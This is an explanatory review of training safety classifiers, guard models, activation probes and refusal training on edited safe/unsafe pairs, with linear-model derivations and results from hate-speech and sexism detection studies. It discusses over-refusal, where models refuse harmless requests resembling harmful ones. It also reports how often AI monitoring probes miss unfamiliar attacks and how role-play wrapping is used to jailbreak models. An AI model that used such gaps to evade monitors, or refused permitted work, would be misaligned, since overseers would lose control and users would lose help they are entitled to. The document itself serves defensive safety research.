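# Training safety classifiers and refusals on examples with the harmful content edited out

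## What is an edited safety pair, and what shortage does it address?

An edited safety pair is an unsafe text, prompt or image together with a version of it from which someone has removed the unsafe part. Developers use these pairs to train classifiers that detect unsafe material and generative models that must decline some requests and fulfil others. Both kinds of system tend to make mistakes on harmless material that looks harmful, and the edited versions provide examples of such material.

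In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) edit a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet at an office and steal the sensitive documents inside. The edited version asks how to "access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents" there "legally and securely". The break-in and the theft are the hazard, meaning the part of an input that makes it unsafe under a stated policy. The request for steps, the cabinet, the documents and the office all stay. The label changes from unsafe to safe, and the right response changes from a refusal to an answer. The edit also removes "locked" and "sensitive" and adds an assurance of legality that few real users would type. These are off-target changes, meaning differences between the two versions other than the hazard. An edit trace is an off-target change left by the editing process itself, such as a language model's habitual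 phrasing or an image editor's texture.

In an image example from *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025), a child sits in a classroom holding a lit cigarette, and the edit replaces the cigarette with a pencil. The child and the classroom stay the same, and the label changes from unsafe to safe. This is a worked example given to the language model that writes the paper's editing instructions. In another example given to that model, a masked attacker with a knife corners a man, and the edit turns the knife into a baseball bat. Most people would still call that scene violent, and the policy the paper applies rules out pictures of people engaging in violence. An edit that leaves the input unsafe but labeled "safe" is called a failed flip.

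The method derives from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), in which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to revise texts so that a different label applied, while keeping the texts coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Training data extended with these edited copies is called counterfactually augmented data. Edited safety pairs are the special case in which the label changes from unsafe to safe.

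### The systems that learn from such pairs

A safety classifier labels an input safe or unsafe, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Developers supply labelled examples, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores fit the labels.

A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system against a safety policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes one that screens each user's request before it reaches the chatbot, so that the application can block the request, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. A companion model, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), screens the chatbot's replies. These guards are small language models. HaloGuard 1.0 comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

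A probe is cheaper still. While a large language model processes a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or word fragment), and a probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. In the simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare, the probe consists of one weight vector *w*. It multiplies *w* with the activation vector *x* of each of the *n* tokens and takes the average:

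score = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

A score above the threshold flags the prompt. The large model computes its activations anyway, so the monitoring adds almost no computation. Google has deployed more elaborate probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

Refusal training works on the chatbot itself. Developers fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals and on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

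loss = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, ℓ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmful half counts. The familiar drawback of refusal training is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes refusal training as a binary decision about whether to comply fully with a prompt or refuse it outright. Its example of how brittle this is comes from OpenAI's o3, which answered a terse technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance but refused a slightly blunter request for the same figures. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies the reply's safety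 by its helpfulness, which leaves room for partial help.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose that 10,000 requests reach a guard model and that 100 of them are unsafe. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it flags, here 396 out of 9,900, or 4%. Real guards have similar rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model has a false negative rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3% across seven public benchmarks, though these are the developer's own measurements.

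At a false positive rate of 4%, 396 of the 486 flags in this example, about four in five, fall on safe requests, because safe requests heavily outnumber unsafe ones. Operators therefore want a much lower rate, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) treats 1% as the rate at which a deployed guard runs. Raising the threshold to reach that rate lets more attacks through. For kinds of attack absent from their probes' training data, David and Fomin put the share caught at 1% in the range of the 43% that another group had measured for its own probes, so more than half got past. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the classifier has to get better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, which depends a good deal on its training data.

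### Why ordinary safe data fall short

The unsafe half of a training set typically comes from collections of harmful prompts or pictures. For the safe half, developers often use whatever is available, such as general instructions, trivia questions or everyday photographs. Safe inputs collected without editing, called natural safe examples, are plentiful, but they differ from the unsafe ones in topic, wording and setting. If the violent pictures show dark alleys and the safe ones show picnics, a classifier can separate them perfectly by lighting alone.

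Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured the extent of this in text. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from prompts in general-purpose collections such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same sources. But this accuracy is weak evidence that the probes detect harm itself, because a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly scored above 95% on the same task.

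Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified most of these rewrites as malicious, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, depending on the model and the collection. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove the phrasing of the malicious prompts, accuracy on the two collections tested rose to between 83% and 100%. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have relied heavily on phrasing. Alarming words also misled them: they classified 40% to 80% of safe questions like "How to kill a Python process" as malicious.

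The same probes also recognised at most 31% of the harmful prompts in the benchmark HarmBench, and in one case none. This test was out-of-domain, meaning its data came from a different source than the training data.

Shortcuts of this kind may not explain the whole failure. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts also did much worse on collections left out of training, but the features that revealed a prompt's source did not cause the drop. Still, the results of Wang and colleagues are hard to explain if the probe has learned what makes a prompt harmful.

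An obvious remedy is to train on safe examples that closely resemble unsafe ones, called "hard negatives", but these are difficult to find. Helbling and colleagues say finely matched image pairs are hard to source in the wild. People rarely take two photographs of the same child in the same classroom, one with a cigarette and one with a pencil. In text, close matches do exist. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend networks. But someone has to find these harmless requests and label them correctly, and according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, many synthetic safety datasets contain too few hard negatives. Xue and colleagues find a related gap in refusal training, where the harmless requests often come from a general collection and have little in common with the harmful ones.

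Editing avoids the search, because every unsafe example already in the collection can yield a safe neighbour. Natural safe examples are still needed, though. *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes boundary false positives, where a safe request shares its topic or vocabulary with a harmful one, from baseline false positives, where the guard flags an everyday request that is far from the policy's boundary. Safe neighbours address the boundary cases, and the HaloGuard developers add a broad stock of ordinary harmless prompts to address the baseline cases.

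### What the edited version is for

Developers put the edited version to three different uses, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

The edited version can serve as a safe-class example. Helbling and colleagues label their edited pictures "safe" and add them to the training data of small image classifiers. The classifiers learn to score the cigarette picture and the pencil picture differently.

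The edited version can serve as a prompt to be answered. In the filing cabinet example, Xue and colleagues pair the original request with a refusal, pair safe requests built from the edited version with helpful answers, and train the chatbot on both. The chatbot isn't given "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so it has to learn the distinction from the replies.

The edited version can also serve as the preferred output in a preference pair. Both members of the pair are then outputs a model might produce, such as two pictures an image generator could draw for the same prompt, one with the hazard and one without. Training makes the preferred output more probable relative to the other, rejected one, commonly through direct preference optimization (DPO). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO with a refusal as the preferred reply and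 compliance with a harmful request as the rejected one. Its preferred replies are fresh answers from the model, but an edited output can be used instead.

"Negative" can mean opposite things in classification and preference training. A classifier's "positive" class is whatever it is looking for, as in a medical test, so the unsafe picture is the positive example and the safe picture, with the pencil, is the negative. Helbling and colleagues accordingly mark the unsafe image with a *p* and the safe one with an *n*. In preference training, people often use "negative" informally for the output that the model should move away from, which is the unsafe one. Using "negative" only in its classification sense and always calling the dispreferred output "rejected" avoids the confusion.

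### Two relatives

Some datasets also include edits that add a hazard to a safe input. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses a hate-speech collection in which annotators rewrote 6,503 hateful texts as harmless ones and 5,759 harmless texts as hateful ones. The paper's sexism data only has edits from sexist to non-sexist. Adding hazards gives a classifier unsafe examples that are close to safe ones, but it means producing new harmful material. Helbling and colleagues edit only towards safety, mainly because the results looked more realistic. They argue that an unsafe picture usually has one thing wrong with it, while a safe picture could become unsafe in many ways. The HaloGuard developers have a language model write a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart together, so neither is strictly an edit of the other.

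Consistency training also uses pairs of similar prompts, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version, which might put a harmful request inside a role-play story or add a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer to a factual question. The wrapping should not change what the model does. In one variant of the method, the model answers the clean prompt, and the developers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for bomb-making help should also refuse it inside a story.

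The right behaviour stays the same however long and elaborate the wrapping is, but in an edited pair it changes with a few words or a small patch of the image. Consistency training on the filing-cabinet pair would teach a model to treat burglary and honest retrieval alike, either by refusing both or by answering both.

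## Why might a near-identical safe example teach more than an ordinary one?

If the harmful examples show dark alleys and the safe ones show picnics, a classifier can tell them apart by lighting alone. In an edited pair, the lighting stays the same while the label changes, so only the removed hazard can explain the new label. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, make this argument about small language models that judge whether a response meets a criterion.

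### A linear model of editing

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, turn this intuition into a small mathematical model, which also shows where the intuition fails. The model divides features into two groups. Robust features have the same relation to the label everywhere, as a visible weapon might have to violence. Spurious features correlate with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, dark lighting is spurious if the violent pictures happen to come from alleys.

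In safety terms, let the label *y* be +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, with equal probability. The robust features *x*ᵣ and the spurious features *x*ₛ then follow the label with some random noise:

*x*ᵣ = *y*·μᵣ + noise

*x*ₛ = *y*·μₛ + noise

Here μᵣ and μₛ are the average feature values of unsafe examples. Safe examples have the same averages with the sign reversed. The classifier computes a score *w*·*x*, and least-squares training picks the weights *w* that minimise the average of (*y* − *w*·*x*)². The solution is

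*w* = Cov(*x*, *x*)⁻¹ · Cov(*x*, *y*)

Cov(*x*, *y*) measures how strongly each feature rises and falls with the label, and Cov(*x*, *x*)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between features. In unedited data, Cov(*x*, *y*) is (μᵣ, μₛ). Nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups of features, so the classifier gives weight to both and goes wrong on examples that have only one of darkness and violence.

An edit adds a vector *z* to the example and reverses its label, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (*x* + *z*, −*y*). The ideal edit moves every robust feature to the average of the opposite class and nothing else:

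*z* = (−2*y*·μᵣ, 0)

Training then uses the originals and the edited copies together. In each pair, the original contributes *x*ₛ·*y* to the covariance between lighting and label. The copy has the same lighting and the opposite label, so it contributes −*x*ₛ·*y*, and the two cancel. The covariance between spurious and robust features cancels in the same way. With Σᵣ for the covariance matrix of the robust features, least squares now gives

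*w* = (Σᵣ⁻¹·μᵣ, 0)

These are the weights a classifier would learn if it were trained without the spurious features. The editor had to leave the lighting unchanged but did not need to know that it was a shortcut.

### When the edit misses something that matters

The same cancellation is harmful if the editor leaves a robust feature unchanged. Suppose the robust features fall into two parts, *x*ᵣ₁ and *x*ᵣ₂, and the edits change only *x*ᵣ₁. Then *x*ᵣ₂ also appears unchanged under both labels, so its covariance with the label falls to zero and the classifier stops using it, as it does the lighting.

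The table below applies the model to three invented picture features: a weapon, a threatening posture and dark lighting. Each feature averages +1 in unsafe pictures and −1 in natural safe ones, with noise of variance 1. The table lists the least-squares weights for a classifier that also has a constant term.

| Training data | Weapon | Posture | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures and natural safe pictures | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
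| Unsafe pictures and copies with weapon and posture edited | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unsafe pictures and copies with only the weapon edited | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe pictures, copies with only the weapon edited, and natural safe pictures, in equal numbers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the editor always removes the weapon and never the threatening posture, the classifier learns to ignore posture. It may then miss an attacker who uses his fists or whose knife is out of frame. This can happen even when every label is correct. For example, replacing a raised knife with a rolled-up newspaper may well leave a harmless quarrel that is correctly labeled "safe". If the posture alone makes the picture unsafe under the policy, the edit has failed to make it safe, and the classifier also learns from a wrong label.

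The last row of the table is closer to how developers build safety datasets. They usually edit examples only from unsafe to safe, and they keep natural safe examples in the mix. The natural examples restore some weight to posture, but they restore exactly as much to lighting. Since the edits changed neither one, the model cannot distinguish posture, which is a useful cue, from lighting, which is a shortcut.

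Joshi and He also work out when incomplete edits leave a classifier worse off than no edits at all. They assume unit variance for all variables, set the squared norms (squared lengths) of μᵣ and μₛ to 1, and test on data in which the spurious features no longer follow the label. Their error measure is the average squared gap between the classifier's score and the score under the ideal weights. Without edited data, the error is 1/6. Let *a* be the squared norm of the edited part of μᵣ. Because the whole of μᵣ has squared norm 1, *a* is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. The paper gives the error with incomplete edits as

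1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*

This exceeds 1/6 when *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. By this calculation, even edits that cover three quarters of the robust signal do more harm than good.

However, the paper's own assumptions imply a lower threshold. The proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data, but both follow the label, so they correlate with each other. Restoring the missing term gives an error of 1/2 − *a*/(1 + *a*), which exceeds 1/6 when *a* is below 0.5. Incomplete edits can therefore still do harm on balance, but only if they miss more than half of the robust signal.

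Nobody can measure *a* for a real dataset, and neural networks are not linear models fitted from scratch. The linear model is mainly useful for predicting that edited pairs weaken shortcuts even if nobody has identified them, and that a narrow range of edits makes the classifier give too little weight to signs of harm the edits don't cover.

### Tests on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues' 2019 dataset allowed a direct test of the first prediction. They trained classifiers on about 1,700 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and tested them on both original reviews and reviews that crowd workers had revised to reverse the sentiment. Trained on the originals alone, a support vector machine (here a linear classifier using word frequencies) scored 80% on original reviews and 51% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. Training it on revised reviews alone produced the opposite failure,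 with 91% on revised reviews and 58% on originals, so edited texts evidently have shortcuts of their own. When trained on both sets, it scored 84% on originals and 87% on revised reviews.

The word weights changed much as the linear model predicts. Linear classifiers trained on either set alone treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers had no reason to change these words when they reversed a review's verdict, so the words appeared under both labels in the combined data and stopped predicting sentiment.

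BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text, relied less on these shortcuts. After training on originals alone, it scored 87% on originals and 82% on revised reviews. To separate the effect of editing from that of a larger dataset, Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 3,400 originals with training on 1,700 originals and 1,700 revised reviews. The mixed set raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 86% to 95% and lowered it on originals from 90% to 89%.

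A test on revised reviews favours a model trained on revised reviews, since the same pool of workers wrote both, so the out-of-domain tests are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, again with training sets of equal size. Classifiers trained on the mixed set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, the gain was three to six points on each source.

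### The same comparison on sentence pairs

This advantage did not appear in natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 8,300 sentence pairs from Kaushik's collection, of which 1,700 were original and about 6,600 were edited. For comparison, they drew five samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI, the dataset of sentences about everyday scenes that had supplied the originals.

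They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its text from ten other sources. The edited set beat the 1,700 originals alone but did no better than an ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the ordinary set, because each edit repeats most of its original.

Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit costs as much as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay crowd workers for edits as training data. In safety, however, a language model can write the edits, and close natural matches are hard to find. The shortcuts probably differ too. SNLI's workers wrote sentences of all three classes about the same scenes, so topic alone is a weak predictor of the label. Safety datasets often take their safe and unsafe examples from different collections, so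 edited pairs have more shortcuts to correct. These differences are reasons to expect better results in safety, but that expectation still needs testing on safety data.

### What happens with unfamiliar edits

Joshi and He tested the second prediction of their model on the same collection. In their example, two children are eating a pizza. If the only edit in the training data changes "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to rely on verbs alone and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

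They sorted the edits by type using grammatical rules and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. They also trained a baseline model on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number words | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
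| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of unedited data. Training on word swaps made the model worse on every other type of edit. The linear model predicts these losses for features that nobody edited. Training on phrase replacements did better, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with several others.

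The negation result is less reliable than the size of the gap suggests, because that test had only 80 examples. Across several different samples of training data, the gap shrank from 14 points to 9. It disappeared when Joshi and He enlarged the training set to 7,000 examples and made only a tenth of them insertions, with both models scoring 77.3%. That fits the last row of the invented example above, in which ordinary data keep the model relying on the unedited cues.

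Training on a narrow set of edits can also help more widely than the linear model implies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits of one type. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on all four other types of edit, by about ten points or more on three. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on two types.

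With the sentence-pair training set fixed at 1,400 examples, out-of-domain accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit. Adding more edits of the usual kinds helped less. The edited sentence pairs beat ordinary ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, and on BoolQ a larger edited set lowered the out-of-domain score. Joshi and He attribute this to the workers editing examples, who keep making the same few kinds of change, while ordinary examples keep introducing new robust features. They also found that the edits had strengthened some existing shortcuts, such as the link between negation words and contradiction.

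Better pretraining reduced the benefit as well. On MNLI, training on edited data raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A model that has already learned many robust features from other text may gain little from edits and may even get worse. Current guard models are larger than RoBERTa and have seen far more text, so the early gains with simple classifiers are a poor guide to how edited pairs will affect them.

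### The case for looser edits

If edits fail because they are too alike, a natural remedy is to allow larger ones. Howard, Singer and colleagues tried this on sentences from film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022). Their method extracts the concepts in a sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A language model tuned on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must include those concepts. The new sentence keeps the topic but can change the grammar and the argument.

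Small automatic edits often fail where a freer rewrite can succeed. One review begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" and ends with the writer eager to buy the game. An older method replaced "Unfortunately" with "Fortunately", which left the review just as positive. One version of a newer method kept the opening and changed the ending, so the writer could not recommend the game.

Howard and colleagues held the training set at 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them edited, and tested the resulting classifiers on other sources. On Amazon reviews, classifiers trained with two versions of the looser edits scored 91.8% and 91.9%. Two methods of minimal automatic editing gave 90.0% and 91.0%, and unedited data gave 90.4%. Gains over unedited data were about one point on Twitter posts and negligible on Yelp reviews. The looser edits consistently beat the automatic minimal ones in these tests,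 and on Amazon they matched edits written by people.

But when Howard and colleagues compared outputs of their own method, the tighter edits did slightly better than the looser ones on Amazon reviews and Twitter posts, and about equally well on Yelp. Dropping the required concepts lowered accuracy on every test except one from the original source. They conclude that the best edit lies between a minimal change and an unrelated example.

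The freer method also often failed to flip the sentiment. When the researchers checked 50 sentences from each method, only about half of those from the tighter version of their own method had changed sentiment. The classifier improved anyway, but this mistake is more serious in safety data, where it labels harmful text as safe.

*CORE* (2022) uses another method to increase variety, and cites Joshi and He's finding as a reason. It searches a collection for naturally occurring text that could suggest a change, then has a large language model use that text to guide the edit. It too reports better out-of-domain performance.

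### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, extend the theory to editors that make mistakes. In their system, one model chooses the passage to edit and sometimes picks the wrong one, such as a sentence about taste in a review of a beer's smell. Suppose it does so in a fraction α of cases, but the replacement is always about the right aspect. In their simplified model, the spurious passage then keeps α/2 of its original association with the label, and the relevant passage loses α/2 of its own. At an error rate of 20%, 10% of the spurious association remains and 10% of the relevant association is lost.

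Plyler and Chi's remedy is to repeat the process. They train a new model on the edited data, use it to choose better passages in the original texts, and edit those texts again. In their theory, this converges on the right passages only if the initial error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, each round makes the results worse until the useful signal is gone. On eight datasets, most of them beer and hotel reviews, the passages chosen by the repeated version matched those marked as relevant by people better than competing methods' choices did. This is evidence that the models rely on the right passages, but it doesn't directly show that they are more accurate on new sources.

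*Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) gives some support to Joshi and He's finding about small datasets, though on artificial data. Adding edited points helped a classifier with 50 training points more than one with 500, and the benefit shrank as the number of edits per point grew.

The tests from 2026 mostly confirm that training on edited texts improves accuracy more on edited texts than on ordinary ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Its best edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but accuracy on ordinary texts only from 87.2% to 88.4%. Edits made with a simple word list slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary texts.

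Edit quality remains a problem even when modern language models do the editing. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models edit texts in six languages. The direct edits changed a classifier's prediction only 34% to 51% of the time on natural language inference, compared with 73% to 92% on topic classification. The effects on accuracy and robustness were mixed, and the researchers blame imperfect edits for limiting the gains. In *Macro* (2026), which covers two multilingual classification datasets, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own edits helped slightly on both datasets, while edits from plain prompting reduced accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%.

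The study by Zangooei and colleagues comes closest to safety classification. For each labelled response, a language model writes a second response to the same query that should receive the opposite label. A separate model must confirm the difference with the two responses shown in both orders. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model, is trained both to label single responses and to pick which of two meets the criterion. Zangooei and colleagues conjecture that this works because the comparison sharply penalises errors about the deciding feature and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

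Adding the pairs raised macro-F1 on a criterion for criminal content from 89.4 to 91.3. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight. On a criterion for unsafe responses, the gain was about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Training on the pairs alone scored only 68.3 on criminal content, so they could not replace ordinary labelled examples.

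The added pairs also made the training set larger than the baseline's, as in the other three studies from 2026. None of them repeats the comparison Huang and colleagues made in 2020, so they don't show whether adding the same number of ordinary examples would have helped as much.

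## Do edited pairs improve detectors of hateful and sexist text?

Studies of hateful and sexist text have compared training sets of equal size, with and without edited copies, which the 2026 studies did not do. When edited copies replace some of the ordinary training examples, detectors usually do better on text from new sources and worse on text from the original source. They also tend to wrongly flag more posts that mention women or minorities.

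Most of the evidence comes from two collections of human-written edits. Indira Sen is the first author of three studies of these collections, from 2021, 2022 and 2023.

### How people wrote the edits

The sexism edits come from *Call me sexist, but*, in which Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers 20 cents per edit. The workers first had to pass a test on the paper's definition of sexism. They then changed sexist messages, mostly tweets, as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. For example, a worker could turn the claim that women are usually less clever than men into the claim that they are equally clever, or that they are usually shorter. The workers produced about 2,200 edits of some 1,300 messages, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% of edits that raters still judged sexist.

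These edits only turn sexist messages into non-sexist ones, because Samory and colleagues wanted non-sexist messages that would be hard for existing detectors to classify. Earlier datasets made the task too easy. On one combination of them, a rule that labelled every message with a gendered word as sexist reached a macro-F1 of 73 out of 100.

The hate speech edits come from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, trying to fool a detector that the team retrained after each round. From the second round on, half of the entries were edits of the other half. The team asked annotators to change as little as possible while making edits that were realistic, clearly met the definition of the new label, and varied in their targets and methods.

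An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council", negate an attack ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK") or turn abuse into praise. Annotators also edited non-hateful text to make it hateful. A second annotator checked every edit, and an expert reviewed the doubtful ones. Even so, 18 edits had the same label as their originals, which the team noticed only after finishing the paper.

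### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Vidgen and colleagues report that accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for their first detector to 95% for their last, over the four rounds. HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short test cases that includes both hateful statements and harmless ones resembling them. But each round also added thousands of new unedited entries, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the edits. The annotators had also worked from a list of known weaknesses in detectors, and HateCheck tests for similar ones.

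Samory and colleagues isolated the effect of the edits better by replacing half of the non-sexist training messages with edited ones while keeping the training set's size and class balance the same. Without edits in training, a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier that uses word frequencies) scored about 90 on ordinary tweets but below 70 when edited messages made up the whole non-sexist half of the test. Training with edits either raised scores on such tests or left them unchanged, and it didn't lower scores on ordinary tweets. On statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism, the best BERT score rose only from 60 to 63.

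*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to hate speech and tested only on unedited texts. Edited texts made up a quarter of the sexism training sets and half of the hate speech training sets. The out-of-domain tests used data from a 2021 competition on sexism detection and a collection of tweets about immigrants and women. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

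| Detector | Same source, no edits | Same source, with edits | New source, no edits | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| BERT, hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, sexism | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression, hate speech | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Every detector lost accuracy on the familiar source and gained on the new one. This result is better than what Huang and colleagues found for sentence pairs, and it fits the expectation that edits help more where the unedited data contain strong shortcuts. Sen and colleagues also attribute the losses to shortcuts, since a detector trained without edits can exploit quirks of its source that still work on a test from that source. A score of 0.66 is still poor, and each task had only one new source.

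The edits did not make detectors robust in every respect. When the researchers replaced words in the hate speech test with synonyms, BERT's score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 if it had been trained with edits, and from 0.98 to 0.96 if it had not. This comparison suggests that edits can hinder detectors on such tests, although the researchers conclude that they neither help nor hinder.

### Can a language model replace the human editors?

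In the 2023 study, Sen and colleagues compared the human edits with edits by three language models. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2, makes generic changes, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, that are not designed to produce a particular label. The prompts for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time) and Flan-T5, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, closely followed the crowd workers' instructions.

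Polyjuice often returned nothing, Flan-T5 sometimes copied its input, and ChatGPT sometimes declined the request, so these models did not produce a usable edit for every original. The table shows how many originals had an edit from each source. There are fewer human edits for sexism partly because people had checked them and removed invalid ones.

| Editor | Sexist to non-sexist (1,244 originals) | Hateful to harmless (6,503 originals) | Harmless to hateful (5,759 originals) |
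|---|---|---|---|
| People | 648 | 6,503 | 5,759 |
| ChatGPT | 1,242 | 6,409 | 5,679 |
| Flan-T5 | 1,141 | 6,065 | 5,130 |
| Polyjuice | 691 | 3,277 | 3,381 |

For the automatic editors, these counts include any output that differed from the original by at least one character and did not match a stock refusal, whether or not the edit worked.

Sen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa detectors on sets of equal size. As before, edits made up half of each hate speech set and a quarter of each sexism set. Another set mixed human and automatic edits. The out-of-domain tests were broader than in 2021, with three new sources for sexism, four for hate speech, and HateCheck for both.

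Training on human edits again lowered macro-F1 on the original source but raised it on nearly all the others. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average out-of-domain score, ahead of ChatGPT's edits. For sexism, a mix of human and automatic edits scored highest among the trained detectors. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 alone gave poor results. The main differences were statistically significant in all five training runs, except for one run in which the sexism mix was not significantly better than ChatGPT's edits alone. The same two kinds of training set also gave the best results when the researchers replaced RoBERTa with other detectors.

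ChatGPT edits cost far less than edits by crowd workers. The study spent a total of $162 to have ChatGPT make about 40,000 edits and label about 100,000 test texts. At 20 cents each, 40,000 crowd-worker edits would cost about $8,000.

Sen and colleagues had ChatGPT label the text to test whether a trained detector is needed at all. Given only instructions and a few examples, ChatGPT often matched or beat the trained detectors. But it did badly on a sexism dataset released after ChatGPT's launch, and the researchers suspect that the older test sets were in its training data.

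### How failed flips become wrong labels

The 2023 study gave every automatic edit the opposite label from its original without checking that the new label was correct. This was deliberate, since automatic editing is attractive mainly because nobody has to read the results. But when an edit fails to remove the sexism, a sexist message enters the training set labeled "non-sexist". The detector learns to ignore whatever the two messages in a pair share, which in these cases includes the sexism.

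To find such cases, Sen and colleagues scored each training example by how much its text helps a model predict its label. The measure, pointwise V-information (PVI), compares two probabilities:

PVI = log₂ P(label given the text) − log₂ P(label without the text)

A clear example with the right label scores close to 1 when the two classes are equally common. A negative score means the model gave the label a lower probability with the text than without it. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is just as much a stereotype. With the label "non-sexist", the edited sentence scored −1.91, which means the model gave that label a probability of only about 13%, compared with about one half without the text.

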